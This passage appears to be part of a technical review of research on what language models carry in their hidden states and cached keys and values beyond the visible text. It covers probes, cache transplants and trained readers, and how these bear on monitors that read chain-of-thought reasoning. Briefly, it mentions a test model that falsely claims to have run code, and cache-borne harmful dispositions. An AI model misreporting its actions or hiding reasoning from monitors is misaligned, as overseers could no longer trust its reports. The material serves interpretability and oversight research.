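Access to earlier positions lowered the loss by 2.05 nats in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one. The myopic model had no incentive to prepare for later tokens but still got about 94% of the benefit, so breadcrumbs explain nearly all of it in a model this small. The third version shows that the ordinary model gave up only 0.02 nats per token by preparing for later tokens.

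Pre-caching mattered more in larger models. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards. They consider pre-caching non-negligible in the largest. These models had gone through ordinary training before the myopic training began, so their gaps aren't directly comparable with GPT-2's. The training texts were also only 64 tokens long. The trend suggests that pre-caching matters more in today's leading models, which can be hundreds of times larger, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

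The same method helps explain why some models benefit from filler tokens. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized models to multiply numbers padded with extra zeros. The ordinary model became more accurate with more zeros. The myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%, perhaps partly because longer inputs are harder to process. Models seem to learn to do useful computation at filler positions because training adjusts that computation to reduce errors at later positions.

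The distinction also matters for oversight. A breadcrumb helped the model choose its next token, so the text is more likely to reflect it than pre-cached information, which may be unrelated to the token the model writes at that position.

### Answers that are readable before the reasoning ends

A probe can sometimes predict a model's final answer long before the model writes it. Boppana and colleagues compared attention probes with a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that read the reasoning so far. On MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall, the probes predicted the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B almost from the start, while the monitor needed much more of the text. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. Stopping the model once the probe's confidence was high cut the number of tokens by up to 80% with similar accuracy.

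On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes also started near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe's and monitor's rates of improvement differed by an average of 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the difference was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so some of the gap remained on the harder questions.

However, Boppana and colleagues deliberately made the monitor a weak baseline. They let it reply "N/A" if the reasoning didn't yet point to an answer, to discourage it from working out the answer itself. The gap therefore shows how late the model reveals its answer, but doesn't show that a reader of the text couldn't have predicted it. Gemini could probably answer many MMLU questions from the question alone, so much of the gap might disappear if conditional probing used Gemini's own answers as the baseline.

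On tasks that require many sequential steps, the answer appears in the hidden states very late. Xu, Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Their probe was 51% accurate just before the model counted the last digit and 94% just after. On simpler knowledge questions, the probe did better than chance from the first few tokens of reasoning, but the model was right more often when it answered immediately. They interpret the early signal as a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a finished plan.

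A probe may also score high because it is detecting the next few words rather than a decision. Just before a model writes a word, its hidden state has to contain what it needs to produce that word, so this can happen when the word is the final answer.

Han and colleagues trained one probe to predict the next candidate the model would mention and another to predict its final answer. They read the hidden states just before the model named a wrong candidate, and used only cases where it hadn't yet named the right one. In Qwen3.5-4B, the next-candidate probe was 97% accurate, compared with 23% for a baseline that only ruled out the right answer. The final-answer probe was 22% accurate, compared with 19% for guessing. Its accuracy rose from 18% sixteen tokens before the model wrote its final answer to 86% one token before.

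The result reversed when Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions, where the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. The model, the task, the positions and the probe all differed from the first experiment, so Han and colleagues can't say what caused the reversal. Researchers who claim to have found an early decision should test for both the final answer and the next candidate.

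### Information the model may never use

Research on rhymes supports the main objection to probes, which is that the model may never use the information they find. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had to continue a poem after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible rhymes before it wrote the second line. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning across 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

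Ma and Rui tested whether probes could predict a rhyming word from the model's hidden states at the line break, about eight tokens before the model writes the word. The probes did much better there than when predicting words the same distance ahead in ordinary text. In Google's Gemma 3 models, they also did better at the line break than at the first token of the new line, and the largest gap grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion.

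They then replaced the hidden states at the line break with states from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, the second line switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of cases. In Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B it almost never did, although probes could read the rhyme at the line break in those models too. These models instead took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. Attention had probably copied information about that word to the line break, where nothing used it.

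Hanna and Ameisen therefore argue that only causal evidence can show planning. By their definition, a model plans a word if its internal representation of that word causes the model to write it later and shapes the words before it. For instance, a model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose "an" before it can write "accountant". Of the five Qwen3 models whose internals they examined, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" reliably. Suppressing its internal features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. On couplets, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead.

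The objection limits what a probe can show about the model, but a probe can still show what information is available to an observer, which is what quantity (b) measures. A monitor with access to the hidden states of Llama 3.1 70B could use the one at the line break to help predict the rhyme, even though the model goes back to the earlier word.

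## Swapping cached keys and values while the text stays fixed

A transplant copies cached keys and values from one run into another while every visible token stays the same. This measures quantity (c), the causal effect of the hidden states. Transplants can therefore directly test which hidden states a model relies on, which probes can't show.

### How a transplant works

The correct answer to the prompt "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93? Answer:" is 128. A second prompt names Schubert instead, who died at 31, so its correct answer is 124.

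1. Choose two prompts that differ in one fact and align token by token. If "Mozart" and "Schubert" each take one token, every later word has the same position in both prompts.
2. Run the model on both prompts and store both caches. Here the Mozart run is the recipient and the Schubert run is the donor.
3. Choose a span whose tokens are identical in both runs, such as "died plus 93? Answer". Overwrite the recipient's keys and values there with the donor's, at every layer.
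4. Let the model process the final colon with this mixed cache, and see whose answer it gives.

The prompt still names Mozart, and the keys and values at his name are still the recipient's own. If the model now answers 124, the hidden states at words that mention neither composer must be the cause. Brauer and colleagues ran this test on rows of dots, and the donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers.

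Researchers usually report the size of the effect as a recovery fraction:

recovery = (patched − unpatched) / (full switch − unpatched).

All three terms use the same measure, such as the model's score for the donor's answer minus its score for the recipient's answer. "Unpatched" is the recipient run without the transplant, and "full switch" is the run on the donor's prompt. Suppose the difference is −4 in the Mozart run, +6 in the Schubert run and +1 after the transplant. The recovery is (1 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.5. Because the difference is now positive, the model answers 124. A recovery of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half the answers change. The fraction can also fall slightly below 0 or rise above 1, and it becomes unreliable if the two original runs hardly differ.

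A researcher can copy the keys, the values or both from one run (the donor) into another. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) compared two runs in which a model emitted the same digit, 1. It created the difference between them by altering an MLP's output in layer 29 just before that digit. Hidden states pass information only to higher layers or later positions, so the change could reach later positions only through the keys and values of layers 30 to 35. The saved caches confirmed that the lower layers were unchanged. Swapping only the values produced about 54% of the shift in the model's preference for the next digit, and swapping only the keys produced about 14%. This fits their roles in attention, where the content a head passes on comes only from the values. *SCIT* (2026) found a sharper split in models that reason in hidden states instead of words. At the last hidden step, copying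 the values alone could transfer the donor's answer, but copying the keys alone could not.

### Blocking attention

A successful transplant shows that the states at a span are enough to change an answer. Researchers test whether the model needs those states by blocking attention to the span. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) traces this method, called attention knockout, to a 2023 paper by Geva and colleagues. They set the attention weights between chosen pairs of positions to zero and found that the information a model needs to recall a fact reaches the final position at particular layers.

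Blocking one layer is rarely enough, because the next layer can read the same position. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) therefore blocked two layers at once, and *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocked either four consecutive layers at a time or all layers. Because any block disturbs the computation, *Deneb-Vritra* also blocked unrelated connections in the same layers as a control. This control matters because some positions receive a lot of attention regardless of their content. The first few tokens of a text are the best-known example, and a model can become unstable without them.

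Blocking attention to a token also removes the token itself along with its hidden states. If the colon can't attend to "died plus 93? Answer", the model loses the 93 and will fail for that reason alone. Unlike a transplant, a block can't separate information in the text from information in the hidden states unless the blocked tokens have no content of their own.

### The same tokens with and without their context

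A third method compares two caches for the same tokens, one computed with the earlier text present and one without it. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) gave five models a prompt that began with a secret code, continued with filler about trees, roads and weather, and ended by asking for the code. The software discarded all but the 512 most recent cache positions as it went. For comparison, each model also processed the last 512 tokens from scratch.

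Neither version had direct access to the code once its own keys and values were removed. With the cache recomputed from scratch, the models scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing among the four candidate codes. With the original cache, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B chose correctly in 100% of trials, Mistral 7B in 97% and Llama 3.1 8B in 82%. Two smaller Qwen models scored 32% and 47%. By Fano's inequality, 97% accuracy means that about 1.8 of the code's 2 bits had passed into the hidden states of later words, before allowing for sampling error.

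The information faded with distance in most models. In a version with a longer introduction to the code, accuracy ten tokens beyond the edge of the cache was 96% for Glimmer, 89% for Mistral and 56% for Llama. The two strongest models have layers that can read only a limited window of recent positions, so they may have learned to pass information along. But the models also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

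A loss of accuracy is harder to interpret than a success. *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?* (Peng, Tang and Jia, 2026) studied systems that save time by caching each retrieved document separately and joining the caches later. Of the questions that models could answer with the documents but not without them, the models got 19–100% wrong when the documents were encoded separately, depending on the model and the dataset.

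Part of that loss must come from caches that fit together badly, rather than from information missing from the cache. When Peng and colleagues surrounded the relevant document with passages from Thoreau's *Walden*, which could hardly have added anything useful to an unrelated document, separate encoding still lost 11–92% of the answers. DeLise and Cromelin's result is safer evidence, because a badly fitting cache wouldn't help a model name the right code.

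### Li's study of cached conclusions

*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) applied these ideas to the kind of decisions an AI agent makes. Prefill is the stage at which a model processes its prompt. In one prompt, a customer-support agent must choose what to do after a customer requests a refund. A field near the top gives the customer's role as "verified_admin" or "suspended_user". A rule further down requires the agent to refer suspended users to another team, and about thirty irrelevant rules follow.

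Li changed the field from one value to the other and compared four versions of the cache.

| Cache | Keys and values at the field | Keys and values after the field | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | Old | Old | 0 by definition |
| Field only | New | Old | −0.03 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.01 in Gemma 2 9B, 0.14 in Mistral 7B |
| Field and everything after it | New | Recomputed | 1.0 |
| Clean run | New | New | 1 by definition |

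The third result follows from the architecture. Nothing before the field depends on it, so recomputing everything from the field onward gives the same cache as a clean run, apart from rounding. Surprisingly, updating only the field's own keys and values (second row) had almost no effect, and the model kept acting on the old role.

Li proposes that the model computes the consequence of the field while reading the prompt and stores it at later positions. The decision then draws on those stored results instead of the field. In the reverse experiment, which supports this explanation, Li left the field alone and replaced the keys and values after it with those from a run that had reached the opposite conclusion. The decision followed the inserted keys and values instead of the field, with a recovery of 0.98 to 1.02 in three models.

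Transplanting a few positions recovered most of the decision. Li ranked the later positions by the effect of transplanting each one alone, then transplanted the top eight together. In two Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B, this recovered 0.74 to 0.79 of the decision, while eight random positions recovered at most 0.035. In one example, the most important positions were the punctuation at the end of the rule and words in the final instruction. Because Li selected the eight for their effect, they were bound to beat random ones, but not necessarily by so much. The gap was smaller in the other two models, Gemma and Mistral, where the top eight recovered 0.96 and 0.94 and random ones recovered 0.48 and 0.53. Li tested those two on a different task, so it is unclear whether the models or the task caused the smaller gap.

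The later positions might hold only a copy of the field. To test this, Li kept the field at "verified_admin" in both prompts and changed the role named in the rule, so the same customer was allowed a refund in one prompt but not the other. Transplanting the states after the changed word transferred the whole decision (0.998 to 1.009), while transplanting the states at the changed word transferred none of it (−0.007 to 0.007).

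This excludes a copy of the field, which was the same in both runs, but the later positions could still hold a copy of the word in the rule. Another of Li's experiments makes that less likely. In it, a linear probe could read the conclusion at these positions across all four combinations of field and rule. Neither word alone predicts the conclusion in that design, so a linear probe would probably fail unless the model had already combined them. The conclusion became readable about twelve layers before the model settled on its decision.

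When Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing before answering, updating only the field recovered the whole decision (1.00, compared with 0.00 without reasoning). In one recorded case, the model wrote 926 tokens of reasoning with the updated field, compared with 249 in a clean run. Li infers that the model went back to the field while reasoning. A conclusion stored in the cache can therefore determine an immediate answer but be overridden when the model returns to the facts in its chain of thought.

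The study has a single author, who works for Pine AI, and its practical aim is to make AI agents cheaper to run. Many of the tests used artificial prompts, and several had only 12 to 18 examples. Updating the field also had a larger effect in some cases, recovering 0.25 to 0.63 of the answer when the model only had to look up a value, and 0.55 when Llama 3.1 70B made decisions based on a stored user profile. The finding therefore applies mainly to conclusions that a model has to derive.

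Li's effect is a large (c), but it doesn't imply a large (b). Anyone who reads the prompt can work out that a suspended user gets no refund, so a competent monitor would gain little from also reading the hidden states.

### Swapping caches between two models

The two runs can also come from different models. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) took three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on 12 tasks, such as always answering in German or giving bad medical advice. It then had the original model answer using the fine-tuned model's cache, and vice versa.

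Habits and dispositions mostly transferred with the cache. For example, fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice can make its answers harmful on other subjects too. In Qwen2.5-7B, 7.2% of the fine-tuned model's answers were harmful in this way, and none of the original model's were. When the original model used the fine-tuned model's cache, it gave such answers 4.8% of the time. Fine-tuned models mostly lost their new habits and dispositions when they used the original model's cache. Skills such as extracting data into a set format generally didn't transfer.

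Extending the swap one token at a time showed that a few positions accounted for most of the effect. Many of these positions held tokens that mark the parts of a conversation and are the same in every prompt. A tendency towards harmful answers can therefore be stored in the hidden states of tokens that look routine. Loos and Eberle used light fine-tuning, and models trained more heavily seemed to depend less on their caches.

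### Recalling a number through a compressed cache

In *ABRIDGEKV*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably a cache can carry one specific fact. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to compress its own chain of thought. After every 512 tokens, the model processes a set of "pause tokens", which have no content. The software then deletes the keys and values for the 512 tokens and keeps those for the pause tokens, which are about a quarter as many.

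The researchers inserted a sentence such as "Denote this intermediate result as Q₇ = 7391" into one block of a solution. One to eight blocks later, they added "Recall that Q₇ =" and checked whether the model's most likely next tokens were exactly those four digits. The model recalled the number in 73% of 372 cases, compared with 98% for a model with a full cache. Recall didn't decline as the distance increased from one block to eight. It fell to zero when the researchers removed the compressed entries for the block containing the number, so the model had no other source for it.

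If the numbers were spread evenly over the 9,000 four-digit values, Fano's inequality implies that the keys and values carried at least about 8.7 of a number's 13.1 bits, at positions whose tokens reveal nothing about it. But training had rewarded this model for storing text in that way, so the figure doesn't apply to an ordinary cache. Each four-digit number also remained in the written text, where a monitor could read it.

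### Auditing answers that may bypass written reasoning

Transplants can also test whether an answer depends on the reasoning that precedes it. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, compared a prompt that contained reasoning with one that didn't. At one layer at a time, they replaced the residual stream at the reasoning's positions with states from the run without reasoning, and measured the drop D in the log-probability of a reference answer. As a control, they did the same at equally many random positions outside the reasoning. Their CoT Mediation Index is

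CMI = (D_reasoning − D_control) / (D_reasoning + D_control),

with negative values and very small drops set to zero. If the drops are 0.6 and 0.2, the index is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

On questions that require several facts, the average index ranged from 0 for Qwen3-4B to 0.12 for a Phi model. On 20 school mathematics problems, the older chatbot DialoGPT scored from 0 to 0.87. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues describe values near zero as "bypass regimes", in which a model appears to reach its answer without using the reasoning.

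The evidence for this is weak. The tested models were given the reasoning in the prompt instead of writing it themselves. In a test on common misconceptions, where the index was almost always zero, the "reasoning" was only the phrase "Let's think step by step." Each test used 10 to 20 questions. The replacement states came from the same position in a shorter prompt, where the word was often different. The published results for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column, which suggests a copying error.

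Even a sound measurement of zero wouldn't prove a bypass. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that a model may read the reasoning in its lower layers and move the result to other positions, so replacing the original states in a higher layer would come too late to affect the answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, found this pattern in Qwen3-4B. Swapping the states at a written step often changed the answer in the lower and middle layers but had no effect from layer 20 of 36 upwards.

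Their design is also much stricter. The model had to follow a chain of two to six made-up facts and write down each step itself. For each step, the researchers changed one fact in a second prompt, so they knew which answer a successful swap should produce. Swapping the states at a step produced that answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for swaps at random positions. Editing the written step instead produced that answer in 88.2% of cases. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the success rate of swaps fell from 68% on two-step chains to 30% on six-step chains.

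These results suggest that the larger model usually relied on the steps it wrote, at least on simple lookups. They don't isolate the hidden-state channel, because the donor run contained a different word at the swapped position. In the lowest layers, swapping the states is almost the same as swapping the word.

### Mixtures that no real run produces

A mixed cache combines states that would never occur together, and the model may respond to the mismatch. Peng and colleagues measured this by taking a relevant document's keys and values from a normal run and inserting them among documents encoded separately. This restored 11 percentage points of the lost answers. The same insertion restored 25 points when the earlier documents also had their normal keys and values. In all seven comparisons, recomputing the document to fit its separately encoded neighbours worked better than inserting its normal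 states, even though the recomputed states remained quite different from the normal ones. If an effect grows sharply when the neighbouring states come from the same run, mixing states from different runs is distorting the result.

More worryingly, an unnatural state can produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that common interventions often create states outside a model's normal range. Some are harmless, but others can activate pathways that stay inactive on ordinary inputs.

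Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built hidden pathways into four models to see whether researchers could detect them. Measuring how far an inserted state lay from normal ones didn't help. On one task, the swaps that worked through a hidden pathway looked more normal than the genuine ones. A better test was to hold later parts of the network within their normal ranges and see whether the effect survived.

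In unmodified models, none of the successful swaps of a whole residual-stream vector failed this test, which is reassuring for transplants. But the test caught at most 2.6% of the successes that came from unusual combinations of individually normal values. It also covered only MLPs at the final position, so it could miss a pathway through attention.

### Backup routes

A transplant or block may have no effect because the same information also reaches the answer another way. In Li's experiment, for example, someone who changed only the field's keys and values might have concluded that the model ignored the customer's role. In the secret-code experiment, later positions could still supply the code after its own positions were gone.

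Changing positions one at a time can do almost nothing even when changing them together does a lot. Peng and colleagues restored the normal keys and values of a single irrelevant document in 24 comparisons, and the number of correct answers changed significantly in only two. Restoring those of all the irrelevant documents significantly raised the number of correct answers in 10 of 12 comparisons. Low recovery from restoring one span is therefore weak evidence that the information isn't passing through hidden states.

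### Misaligned positions

Most current models rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position, and the cache usually stores the rotated version. A key copied to another position therefore has the wrong angle unless the software corrects it. When Li moved a stored user profile, the model's decisions matched those of a full run 18% of the time without this correction and 78% of the time with it.

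*Written as a Record, Read as an Address* (2026) avoids the problem by checking before each transplant that the spans occupy identical positions and that the text before them has the same length. A useful further check is to use a donor with the same fact in different words, because if that transplant changes the answer, something other than the fact is responsible. When Li replaced everything after the field with states from such donors, the model's preference moved by only 2–4% of the gap between the two decisions.

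### Corrupted answers that count as transfers

A damaged cache can make a model stop giving its original answer without giving the donor's instead. In Loos and Eberle's experiments, fine-tuned models using the original model's cache got stuck repeating text in 17–41% of answers on one task. A researcher who measured only the loss of the fine-tuned skill would have mistaken these failures for evidence that the cache stored the skill.

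The copying procedure can also cause damage. Lorup therefore included eight swaps between caches already known to lead to the same text. Different text after any of these swaps would have pointed to a fault in the procedure.

*Written as a Record, Read as an Address* reports donor binding, the share of answers that match the donor minus the share that match the recipient. Suppose 30% of answers match the donor after a transplant, 10% match the recipient and 60% match neither. Counting every changed answer as a transfer would give 90%, but donor binding is 20 percentage points.

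## Finding information that is stored but not used

A transplant can miss information that a model stores but doesn't read, because swapping that information has no effect on the answer. Training a new reader on the unchanged cache can reveal it.

*Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, by Lingfeng Wu and Behzad Shomali of the University of Bonn, uses short puzzles to find information that a model stores but does not use. For example, a prompt might put a needle in Box F and a comb in Box B, continue "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B." and end "Box F contains:". A model could work out the new contents while reading the swap line, or only when it reaches the final line.

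Earlier studies found that models delay applying changes until they reach the question. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) found that Gemma and Llama models apply the swap at that point, then retrieve the object from the place where the prompt first mentioned it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes on the last token before the answer. The probes were nearly 90% accurate about the box in the question, but less than 30% accurate at locating every object mentioned. The updated contents could not be recovered with probes at the operation phrases either.

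Transplant experiments seemed to give the same result. Wu and Shomali hid the lines that described the boxes, so that the model could use only the swap line, and replaced the swap line's keys and values with those from a donor run with different items. In each of three models, this produced the donor run's answer in at most 3 of 32 cases.

### A frozen writer and a trained reader

Wu and Shomali then trained a reader in four steps:

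1. The original model, which they call the writer, processes the prompt up to the end of the swap line and stores its keys and values. Its weights never change.
2. When the model processes the question, the software blocks attention to the description lines. The swap line stays visible, but it names two boxes and no items.
3. A low-rank adapter modifies the model at the question and answer positions only. It leaves each attention matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, BA. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million.
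4. Training adjusts the adapter until the model gives the right answer as often as it can from what it can still see.

The writer fills the cache with the adapter switched off, so training can't add anything to the cache. If the trained reader answers "comb", the information must have come from the keys and values at the swap line. The method also avoids mixed caches. *Close Enough is Nowhere Near* (2026) found that a frozen transformer reads another model's cache correctly only if that cache is very close to the one the transformer would have computed itself.

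A second task used code. Each prompt assigned values to four variables, as in "a = 14", then gave an operation, such as swapping two of them with "a, b = b, a", and asked for the value of one. The table shows how often readers answered correctly when they could see only the operation line. The ranges cover three training runs and, for the boxes, two questions.

| Task and model | Untrained reader | Ordinary fine-tuning | Trained with descriptions hidden |
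|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 0–9% | 75–97% |
| Boxes, Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 3–25% | 88–97% |
| Boxes, Mistral 7B | 0–6% | 0–25% | 78–100% |
| Code swap, Llama 3.1 8B | 15.2% | 11.2–14.2% | 61.0–68.8% |

The code result is stronger because it comes from 300 new items, while the box test used only 32 sets of items.

### Controls

Ordinary fine-tuning used the same examples, in the same order and for the same number of steps, but left the description lines visible during training. It barely helped once the researchers hid those lines, so practice at the task doesn't explain the gain.

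When the operation line was hidden as well, every reader's score on the code task fell to 5–9%, about the 6% expected from guessing. With only the swap line visible, all three untrained models could still name one of the swapped boxes every time, which suggests that their low scores were not due to confusion over the unusual mask.

To check that the answers came from the stored values, Wu and Shomali replaced the operation line's keys and values with those from a prompt whose values were all different. The trained readers then gave the original answer only 1–4% of the time.

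They also added the filler line "# state saved" after the swap and gave the readers only that line. Its tokens had drawn on even more of the prompt, yet accuracy was 5.5%. This shows that the readers weren't extracting values from just any later text. However, the readers were trained on the operation line, so one trained on the filler line might still recover information from it.

### From accuracy to bits

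Fano's inequality can turn these accuracies into lower bounds on the information in the cache. Its simple form requires all possible answers to be equally likely. The paper describes the values as random numbers from 10 to 25 without naming a distribution, but it gives the loss from guessing as 2.77 nats. This is ln 16, which implies all 16 values are equally likely, so the initial uncertainty is 4 bits.

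The untrained reader was right 15.2% of the time, so its error rate ε is 0.848 and h(ε) is 0.615 bits:

4 − 0.615 − 0.848 × log₂ 15 = 0.07 bits.

One trained reader was right 62.7% of the time, so ε is 0.373 and h(ε) is 0.953 bits:

4 − 0.953 − 0.373 × log₂ 15 = 1.59 bits.

The other two trained readers, at 61.0% and 68.8%, give 1.51 and 1.89 bits. The untrained reader's 95% confidence interval, 12% to 18%, corresponds to 0.03 to 0.12 bits.

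All the readers had the same kind of unmodified cache, so these are lower bounds on the same quantity. The operation line's keys and values carry at least about 1.6 bits about the answer, and the untrained reader's score is a much looser lower bound. Subtracting 0.07 from 1.59 doesn't give the amount of information that the untrained model fails to use, because a model's scores can contain information that its top answer doesn't reveal. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example with two possible answers. The model always gives answer 0 a score of 0, and gives answer 1 a score of −2 when 0 is correct and −1 when 1 is correct. It always picks 0, but its score for answer 1 shows which answer is correct.

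Similarly, with the boxes, transplants in the untrained 1-billion-parameter model moved the scores towards the donor's answer in all 32 cases but changed the answer in only one.

A reader's loss can reveal more than its accuracy does. When Wu and Shomali trained a reader on the operation "a = b", its loss on the value of a fell to 1.09 nats, which is 1.68 nats (2.4 bits) below guessing. This figure comes from the last 64 training steps rather than a separate test, so it is less reliable than the bounds above.

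The assumption of equal likelihood can fail if a researcher selects only some of the trials. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* tested whether Qwen2.5-3B could recall one of about 50 words from earlier in a prompt. The model chose the right word on 25.5% of trials, which gives a lower bound of 0.64 bits. On trials where it answered with a wrong word from the list, a linear probe found the right one 73.9% of the time. The same formula gives 3.3 bits for these trials, but the paper treats this as a rough guide because the 50 words may not be equally likely among the errors.

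### Routing and payload

Cached states can influence an answer by directing the model to a place in the text or by supplying the value themselves. Wu and Shomali call these routing and payload, following *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025).

Prakash and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one story the drinks were beer and coffee, and the correct answer was coffee. They replaced the residual stream at the final colon with the one from a second story that had different drinks. When they did this at layers between 34 and 52, the model's answer changed to beer, the other drink in the first story. When they did it beyond layer 56, the answer changed to tea, which appeared only in the second story. The middle layers therefore held a reference to a place in the story, and the later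 layers held the drink itself.

For the code task, suppose the recipient's prompt contains a = 14, b = 18, c = 20 and d = 11, followed by "a = b + 1", so the correct value of a is 19. The donor's prompt has the same four values but the operation "a = c + 1", which gives 21. After receiving the donor's keys and values for the operation line, the untrained model answered 21 on 64% of items like this one, compared with 1% without a transplant. The transplanted states directed the model to the line "c = 20", where it read 20 and added 1. It did not take the donor's answer directly from the cache, because the share fell to zero when the researchers hid that line.

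This is good evidence of routing, but not of information beyond the text. The donor's operation line contained a c where the recipient's had a b, so the transplant also replaced the effect of that letter.

The payload test avoids this problem. The donor now has the same operation as the recipient, "a = b + 1", but b is 22 instead of 18. With all four description lines hidden, a reader can answer 23 only by using the donor's states. The three trained readers gave the donor's answer on 47–51% of items, compared with 12% for the untrained model. The rate was at most 5% without a transplant or with an unrelated donor.

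Wu and Shomali traced the value to a single token, the b in "a = b + 1", mainly in layers 12 to 15 of 32. Transplanting that token's keys and values alone worked as well as transplanting the whole line. When asked for b instead of a, the trained readers gave 22. The cache therefore held b's value, and the readers added the 1 after receiving the question.

The untrained model's routing depends on the same token and the same layers. Overwriting the states there lowered its accuracy by 75 percentage points, even though every value was visible in the text, so the model uses these states mainly to find the right line. The trained readers also often used them to find a line when they could. They gave the donor's answer on 30–51% of items when another visible line contained 22, and much less often when that line was hidden. When 22 appeared nowhere in the text, they gave the donor's answer on only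 10–19% of items.

### Looking a value up or working it out

The extra 1 shows that the reader does at least some computation of its own. It's unclear whether the 22 is stored ready to use or the reader has to reconstruct it from other traces of the prompt. The adapter had 13.6 million trainable parameters, and Wu and Shomali didn't test how accuracy changes with its size. When they trained only the query and key matrices, which control where attention goes, accuracy on the two questions was 71% and 80%. When they trained only the matrices that control what attention passes on, accuracy was 70% and 34%. Either part could learn the task, so these results don't show whether the reader has to reconstruct the 22.

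The lower bound in bits holds in both cases, since the answer still has to come from the cache. But a more powerful reader gives weaker evidence about what the model has worked out, since an unlimited reader could recover the prompt and work out the answer itself.

Varying the number of trainable parameters could help distinguish information a model already stores from information it learns during training. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. *Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one.

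In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used this difference to find hidden behaviours. Their test model, Qwen3.6-35B, sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. Training only 5% of an adapter on examples of this produced the behaviour 64% as strongly as training the whole adapter. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search had ever found in this model. Training the whole adapter taught the model all three behaviours.

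If a cache reader still did well with a few thousand trainable parameters, a simple lookup would be the more likely explanation. This would not be proof, because Kane and colleagues compared behaviours rather than ways of reading a cache.

### How far the result depends on training

The trained readers did poorly outside their training range. When the values came from 30–45 instead of 10–25, accuracy fell to 3%, 4% and 17%. The problem was out-of-range answers. Two of the readers scored 71% and 86% when only the other values were outside the range, but 4% and 5% when only the answer was. Training on values from 10 to 99 raised accuracy on 30–45 to 36–47%, but accuracy on 200–299 stayed below 3%. A reader trained on three box operations answered "nothing" in all 256 tests of a fourth operation.

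The information was presumably still in the cache in many of these cases, so a trained reader's failure to find it is weak evidence that nothing is stored. Training can even make a reader worse at finding information. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, studied activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. The states came from models that had learned to give clues to a secret word without saying it. An oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with the same secret word named it 35% of the time, although probes could still find the word inside those oracles.

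More varied training helps activation oracles. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) progressively added new kinds of tasks to the training, and the full mixture gave the best result in 10 of 12 comparisons.

### Other tasks and larger models

Trained readers also outperformed untrained ones on tasks that didn't involve boxes or code. In short stories where someone moves an object, Wu and Shomali hid everything except the move and asked where the object had been at the start. Llama 3.1 8B answered 4% of these questions correctly with an untrained reader and 97–100% with a trained one. On school mathematics problems with the question and the last line of the solution hidden, training the reader raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 2% to 21–23%.

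On MMLU, the 8-billion-parameter model already used what it had stored about the question, without further training. It scored 60% when it could read only the cached answer choices, compared with 64% when it could also read the question. It scored 30% when it had processed the choices after a different question.

Larger untrained models can do this too. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of facts followed by updates, hid the outdated facts and asked about the past. Qwen3-32B answered 82% of these questions correctly. When the researchers recomputed the later states with the outdated facts hidden, accuracy fell to 45%.

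In *KV-Repurpose*, Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026) had GPT-OSS 120B read a surname and then a document, and kept only the document's key-value cache. When they reused that cache in a new prompt, the model gave the right surname at least once in three attempts for 35 of 100 names. It never did so when the original prompt had contained no name.

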